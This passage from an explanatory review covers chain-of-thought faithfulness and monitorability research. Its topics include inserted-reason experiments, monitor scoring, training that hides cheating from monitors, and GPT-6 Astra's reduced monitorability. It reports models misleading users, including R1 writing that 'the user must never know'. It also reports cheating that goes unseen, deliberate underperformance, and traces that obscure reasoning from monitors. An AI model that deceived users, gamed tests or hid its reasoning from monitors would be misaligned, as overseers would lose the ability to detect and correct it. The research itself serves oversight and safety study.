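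Some reasons were plausible, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme, for instance that the model should avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B each answered every request 100 times with no inserted reason, 100 times with a plausible one and 100 times with an extreme one, for a total of 45,000 samples.

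The researchers then asked why the item was missing. They counted a reply as an admission only if it presented the inserted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Item still listed: extreme reason | Item still listed: plausible reason | Admitted: extreme reason | Admitted: plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
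| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so text in the trace affected their answers. Their explanations seldom mentioned the extreme reason and usually gave others, such as covering a range of scientific fields.

The admission rates for the plausible reasons may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 altered traces. If they did ask every time, many of R1's lists still contained the item, so there was nothing to admit. Counting only the lists without the item could raise R1's rate for plausible reasons from 35% to as much as 63%, but would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%.

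The test also measures what a model writes when someone later asks about its answer, which isn't quite the same as what the answer itself reports. Ordinary chat software usually drops the old trace by then, but R1 clearly still had access to it in two conversations reproduced by the researchers. In one, it referred back to its resentment of humanity, planned an academic-sounding excuse and wrote that "the user must never know".

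That answer was clearly misleading, but the setup encouraged it. A system message had told R1 that its thinking section was private and that users couldn't see it without permission. The inserted text also described the decision as the model's own, not the user's request. When the researchers put a similar reason in the user's message instead, R1 said it had left the item out because the user had asked it to.

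### How often do unaltered texts disagree?

In all three main experiments, researchers planted something in the prompt or the trace, so the results don't show how often the trace and the answer disagree in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues also checked traces without inserted errors. On two sets of mathematics problems, the four models got the trace right and the answer wrong, or the reverse, in at most 2.6% of cases.

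Santano tested models on open-ended ethical questions and on multiple-choice questions about a model's own situation, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Between 0% and 26% of replies were inconsistent, depending on the model and the test. On the ethical questions, the share was about 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% for gpt-oss-120b.

The 26% came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions. Santano had only a summary of each trace, which may have left out the step that led to the answer. Santano's categories also include traces that are confused or contradict themselves, even if the answer follows from their last line, so the rate is not only the share of answers that depart from their traces.

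The final answer can differ from the reasoning trace more often when a user challenges the model. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models' answers up to eight times without giving any new evidence. After a single "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through a question about tonsils again, concluded in its trace that C was correct, and answered D.

On a set of general-knowledge questions that it first answered correctly, Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer under pressure 12% of the time with its trace on and 30% with it off. With the trace on, the trace still reached the right answer at the first switch in about half of these cases. With the trace off, the model's reasoning was still right in only 13% of them. Right reasoning with a wrong answer therefore occurred on about 6% of the questions with the trace on and 4% with it off.

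When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the trace's conclusion, accuracy on these questions fell by 2.6 points. They suggest that the traces also contained the wrong option the user had pushed, and that the model sometimes chose that option instead.

### Testing the answer's explanation separately

A worked answer written after a reasoning trace is a second account of the reasoning, so evidence about the trace may not apply to it. In Young's data, 88% of traces contained a keyword for the hint but only 33% of answers did. Testing only the traces would have missed most of the omissions in the answers, which are what users read.

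Researchers could test whether the explanation in the final answer affects the result by inserting a mistake into it, as Lanham and colleagues did with ordinary worked answers. Suppose a model has reached 24 dollars in its trace and begins its answer with "18 pens make 6 sets". Researchers could change the 6 to a 5 and let the model finish. If it writes 20 dollars, the explanation affected the result. If it still writes 24, it may be relying on the trace or working the sum out again.

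Neither result shows whether the explanation matches the trace, so researchers have to compare the two texts as well.

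## How useful are reasoning traces for oversight, and what makes them less so?

Final answers often leave out what influenced them, so people trying to catch a model cheating or exceeding its instructions have good reason to read its reasoning trace too. Models write far more than people can check, so developers have a second model, called a monitor, read the traces and flag anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace an action with a safer one or ask a person to investigate.

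How useful reasoning traces are for oversight depends on monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes or does. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unapproved strategies and attempts at unauthorized actions among the things good monitoring can detect.

### How monitorability differs from faithfulness

A monitor doesn't need a complete account of how the model reached its answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that works through a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace isn't fully faithful, because it leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can fill in that step can easily follow it.

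Monitorability depends on both the model that writes the trace and the monitor that reads it. Monitoring can fail because the trace lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it.

Even a misleading trace can be useful to a monitor. For example, a model may present its choice as independent but still mention a professor's suggestion. Guan and colleagues care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability, partly because complete faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure.

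How monitorable a trace is always depends on what the overseer wants to know, though. A trace can clearly show whether a model cheated on a programming test without making it easy to tell whether the model was flattering the user. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that the company's models were very monitorable overall, but that their monitorability was very low on one test of whether they had adjusted their answers to please someone.

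### A score for monitors

OpenAI's score multiplies two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 programming attempts. A monitor flags 15 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 honest ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 15/20 = 0.75, its true negative rate (TNR) is 72/80 = 0.90, and its score is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675.

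A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags nothing also scores 0, even though it would judge 80 of the 100 attempts correctly. One that flags half of the attempts at random scores about 0.25.

Other common measures more easily give a poor monitor a high score. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post about the choice of measure, considers a monitor that flags every case when 99.9% of cases have the property it is meant to detect. The monitor scores 0.999 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure for this kind of task, even though it never identifies a case without the property.

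The score doesn't reflect how rare the behaviour is. If the monitor in the example read 100,000 attempts and the model cheated in only 100, it would catch 75 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Such a monitor may still be worth using. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that false alarms matter less when having the model try again takes few resources.

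To allow for chance in hint tests, OpenAI has the model answer each question 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. If the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it, the hint accounts for 60 of those 80 percentage points, or three quarters of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint. The score for these tests uses this ratio.

With so few attempts, a hint that does nothing will seem to have an effect nearly half the time. The original method kept every question where this happened. As a result, one test seemed to show that a model's deliberate underperformance became harder to detect late in training. When Guan and colleagues read the replies, they found that many of the wrong answers weren't deliberate. Their revised method uses 60% of the attempts to decide whether the hint had a clear effect and computes the score from the rest,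 so the same chance result can't both qualify a question and affect its score. With this method, too few questions qualified late in training for a reliable score, and the apparent decline in detectability disappeared.

### Reading the trace or only the actions

OpenAI's suite contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can detect the change's influence. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest have the monitor predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

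In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already found this in 2025 for programming tasks done by OpenAI's o3-mini, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than o3-mini, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use trusted weaker models to monitor untrusted stronger ones.

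The trace helps most when misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. If a model does badly on a piece of safety research, its actions alone rarely show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, notes that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough to flag without the trace.

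In the 2025 study, models were easier to monitor when they wrote longer traces. More capable monitors did better, and letting a monitor reason for longer helped more when it could read the trace. OpenAI's researchers also tried asking the model afterwards whether it had used the hint or done anything "sketchy". This helped, but less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new trace before it. As in the studies that compare traces with final answers, models revealed more in the trace than in the reply to the user.

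OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. However, the tests may be unrealistic, and models may recognize them as tests. Monitorability is also statistically hard to measure in a well-behaved model, because the monitor has few examples of misbehaviour to detect.

### Why hard tasks put reasoning into text

Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from several AI companies and other organizations, argue that traces are useful for safety because transformers have limited depth, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require long planning. If so, some of that planning must appear in the trace.

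Reasoning traces are little help for oversight unless people can understand them. Models learn ordinary language in pretraining, and Korbak and colleagues expect them to keep using words roughly as people do unless something causes them to change.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to write out its reasoning and merely tending to. A model may write its reasons out of habit even on tasks it could do without written steps. Traces have contained remarks such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and one model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. Such remarks help a monitor, but a model that writes them only out of habit could also leave them out. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far is due to necessity and how much to habit.

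They also acknowledge other gaps in the argument. A model might write only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely give AI systems access to important infrastructure or accounts. As models become able to do more without written steps, the argument applies to fewer tasks.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. If training made a model harder to monitor, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. Under these recommendations, a developer could still accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in how the model behaves.

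### Rewarding or penalizing the trace

A developer could also use a monitor that can recognize cheating to train the model, by penalizing the model whenever the monitor flags its trace.

Penalising a model for cheating that shows up in its reasoning trace works only when the monitor flags the trace. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 1 point if the monitor flags the trace. On a hard problem, honest attempts pass 10% of the time, so they earn 0.1 on average. An attempt that cheats earns 0 if it is flagged and 1 if it isn't. Training will therefore favour honest attempts over flagged cheating, but it will favour unflagged cheating over both.

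Baker and colleagues found that a moderate amount of training against the monitor made the model behave better. With too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention in the trace. A developer relying only on the monitor's reports would have thought the problem was solved.

Developers may reward a model for short, tidy or inoffensive traces without meaning to hide anything. DeepSeek, for example, applied a harmlessness reward to R1's traces. Korbak and colleagues warn that any such reward might make the trace less faithful. But they also think supervising the reasoning could make models reason more safely, and they consider the trade-off unresolved.

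OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on its reasoning traces, but it has disclosed that it accidentally graded them while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. These results suggest that some pressure is tolerable, which is consistent with what Baker and colleagues found for moderate training. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would make traces harder to monitor, but nobody has established how much.

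### When only the answer earns a reward

Leaving the reasoning trace ungraded only partly protects it from training pressure. With an algorithm like GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, a low score for the answer also makes the whole trace before it less probable.

If a model often takes forbidden shortcuts that it considers in its trace, penalizing those shortcuts in the answer also makes it less likely to write about shortcuts. This is partly welcome, because the model considers fewer of them. But training would equally favour an attempt that took a shortcut without mentioning it, if the grader missed the shortcut.

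The same weights also produce both the trace and the final answer, so training one can change the other. Developers often train models to give final answers that people prefer, and Korbak and colleagues suggest that this may also make traces more presentable. They describe two less direct ways that training could make traces less useful for oversight. People who see the trace while rating an answer may let it affect their rating. And if a developer repeatedly uses a monitor that reads traces to find and fix flaws in its training tasks, the remaining flaws will be the ones the traces didn't reveal.

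A limit on length is another source of pressure, since it gives the model a reason to write less of what it is thinking.

There is little direct evidence on this. In 2025, OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards. This is good evidence that ordinary training at the time didn't quickly reduce monitorability, but two runs can't show what happens with much more training, and OpenAI didn't rule out a decline at larger scales.

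### Pretraining, architecture and text by other models

A developer can choose not to grade traces, but it can't so easily give up better pretraining. Researchers often measure a base model's quality by its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity.

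OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses a model's capability without chain of thought (CoT) as one proxy for monitorability. It reports that base models with lower perplexity are more capable without CoT, and that some architecture changes also increase this capability.

The other proxy is how well a model can control what it writes in its trace. OpenAI found this ability to be weak in the reasoning models it had tested earlier in 2026 but much stronger in Astra. Reinforcement learning can strengthen it, and so can training on text that other models wrote. Developers now add a lot of model-written reasoning to pretraining, so this pressure may also be hard to avoid.

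OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. The control proxy is probably the less reliable of the two. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares it with monitorability scores across 12 models and finds that the relationship varies with the kind of control and monitoring test, so a model that scores high on control isn't necessarily hard to monitor in every way.

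The link with perplexity has become a policy question because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity figures for their base models. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that improving perplexity consistently increases what models can do without written steps. draganover calls on every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

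A developer can recover some monitorability by using a smaller model. In its 2025 study, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning problems. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often replace a large one at low reasoning effort. The smaller model was nearly as capable and easier to monitor, but it needed more computation to answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

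### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Guan and colleagues had promised in April that OpenAI would publish such results with its new reasoning models. The system card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 2025 suite and three newer tests.

A monitor that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, and so did a monitor that read everything, which is the setup OpenAI uses in practice. But a monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol.

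Most of the decline in the trace scores came from shorter traces. At the same effort setting, Astra's traces were shorter than Sol's, were more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, much of the difference disappeared among the longer traces. At medium effort, where Astra's traces were much shorter, Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

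Trace length only partly explains how much a trace reveals. In one set of health questions, the prompt included the patient's own opinion, which changed Astra's answers. Astra's traces, even long ones, justified those answers as if it had reached them independently. Yet its final answers mentioned using the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. For this influence, Astra became more open with the user and less open in its trace, the reverse of the usual pattern. In some programming tasks, Astra's short traces were also worded more vaguely than Sol's about whether it was getting around a rule.

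Sol was also the monitor in these comparisons. Its own style of reasoning may be easier for a model to read than a newer model's, which might explain a little of the difference, but it can't explain the empty traces.

Some of the apparent improvements weren't real either. Astra scored better than Sol on one test of whether a model asks for confirmation, mainly because the monitor had misjudged Sol twice.

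OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the main protection against harm is the model's own good behavior, with monitoring as an additional layer. In a simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious problems for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade them. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required it to write out. It extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, and said it would not accept further losses beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model behaves well.

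These arguments have some merit, but two of them are weaker than they seem. A monitor that misses more will also raise fewer flags, so the fall from 73 to 34 may partly reflect lower monitorability rather than better behaviour. The evidence of evasion came from tests that encouraged it, but Astra's trace scores also fell in the ordinary tests, where nobody had asked it to hide anything.

The critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that OpenAI's use of a looped transformer would normalize the technique, and that other companies would extend it until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, warned that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,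 to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". According to TNW (2026), people on both sides, including Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, had signed a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. They had agreed that developers should measure monitorability and take it into account. In an essay for OpenAI, Pachocki also wrote that the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that broader interventions were needed.

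OpenAI measured monitorability and published an unfavourable result, as the paper had recommended. But the paper let each developer decide how much loss of monitorability is too much, and OpenAI's system card doesn't state the company's limit. The critics' concern about architecture also gained some support in November, when an OpenAI study found that some architectural changes let models do more without written steps.

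The trend extends beyond one comparison between two OpenAI models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Training a model to be monitorable

If training can make traces less informative, it might also make them more informative. One option is to reward a model when a monitor judges it correctly, but *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, notes that the resulting improvements can be small or work only for that monitor. The researchers instead reward traces that are informative about the model's own output.

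They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the trace s reduces uncertainty about the output y:

I(s; y) = H(y) − H(y | s).

Suppose a model complies with half of a set of risky requests and refuses the rest, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will comply with a given request. If its traces always make clear which it will do, H(y | s), the uncertainty left after reading the trace, is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If every trace contains only a statement that the request needs careful thought, reading it doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 0.

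This reward doesn't need a monitor or labels for good and bad behaviour. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model could earn reward by leaving its intentions out of the trace, but that would not earn this reward because the omission makes the output harder to predict.

A trace written in a private code could also be informative, since mutual information doesn't depend on whether a person can read the trace. The researchers therefore add a constraint that penalizes new relationships between traces and outputs, so that the model can't easily give old words new meanings. They also focus training on the least informative traces.

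*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a summary of the same work, describes tests on three models whose traces had become less monitorable. Training had compressed one model's traces, taught another to obscure its reasoning from a monitor, and exposed the third to artificial documents that also made its traces less monitorable. The method improved monitorability in all three. On models with undamaged traces, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and increased the trace's influence on the final answer.

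These results show that lost monitorability can be recovered, at least when researchers caused the loss deliberately. Astra may be a harder case, because much of its decline seems to come from not needing to write as much. Even if a reward strengthens a model's habit of writing down its reasons, the model still won't need to write them down for tasks it can already do without them, so the safety argument from hard tasks would still apply to fewer tasks.

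Mutual information with the output is also an incomplete target. A trace containing only "I will answer B" predicts the answer perfectly but doesn't show whether a hint led to that answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) addresses this problem with three training methods designed to make the trace show the influence of a hint or other change in the prompt.
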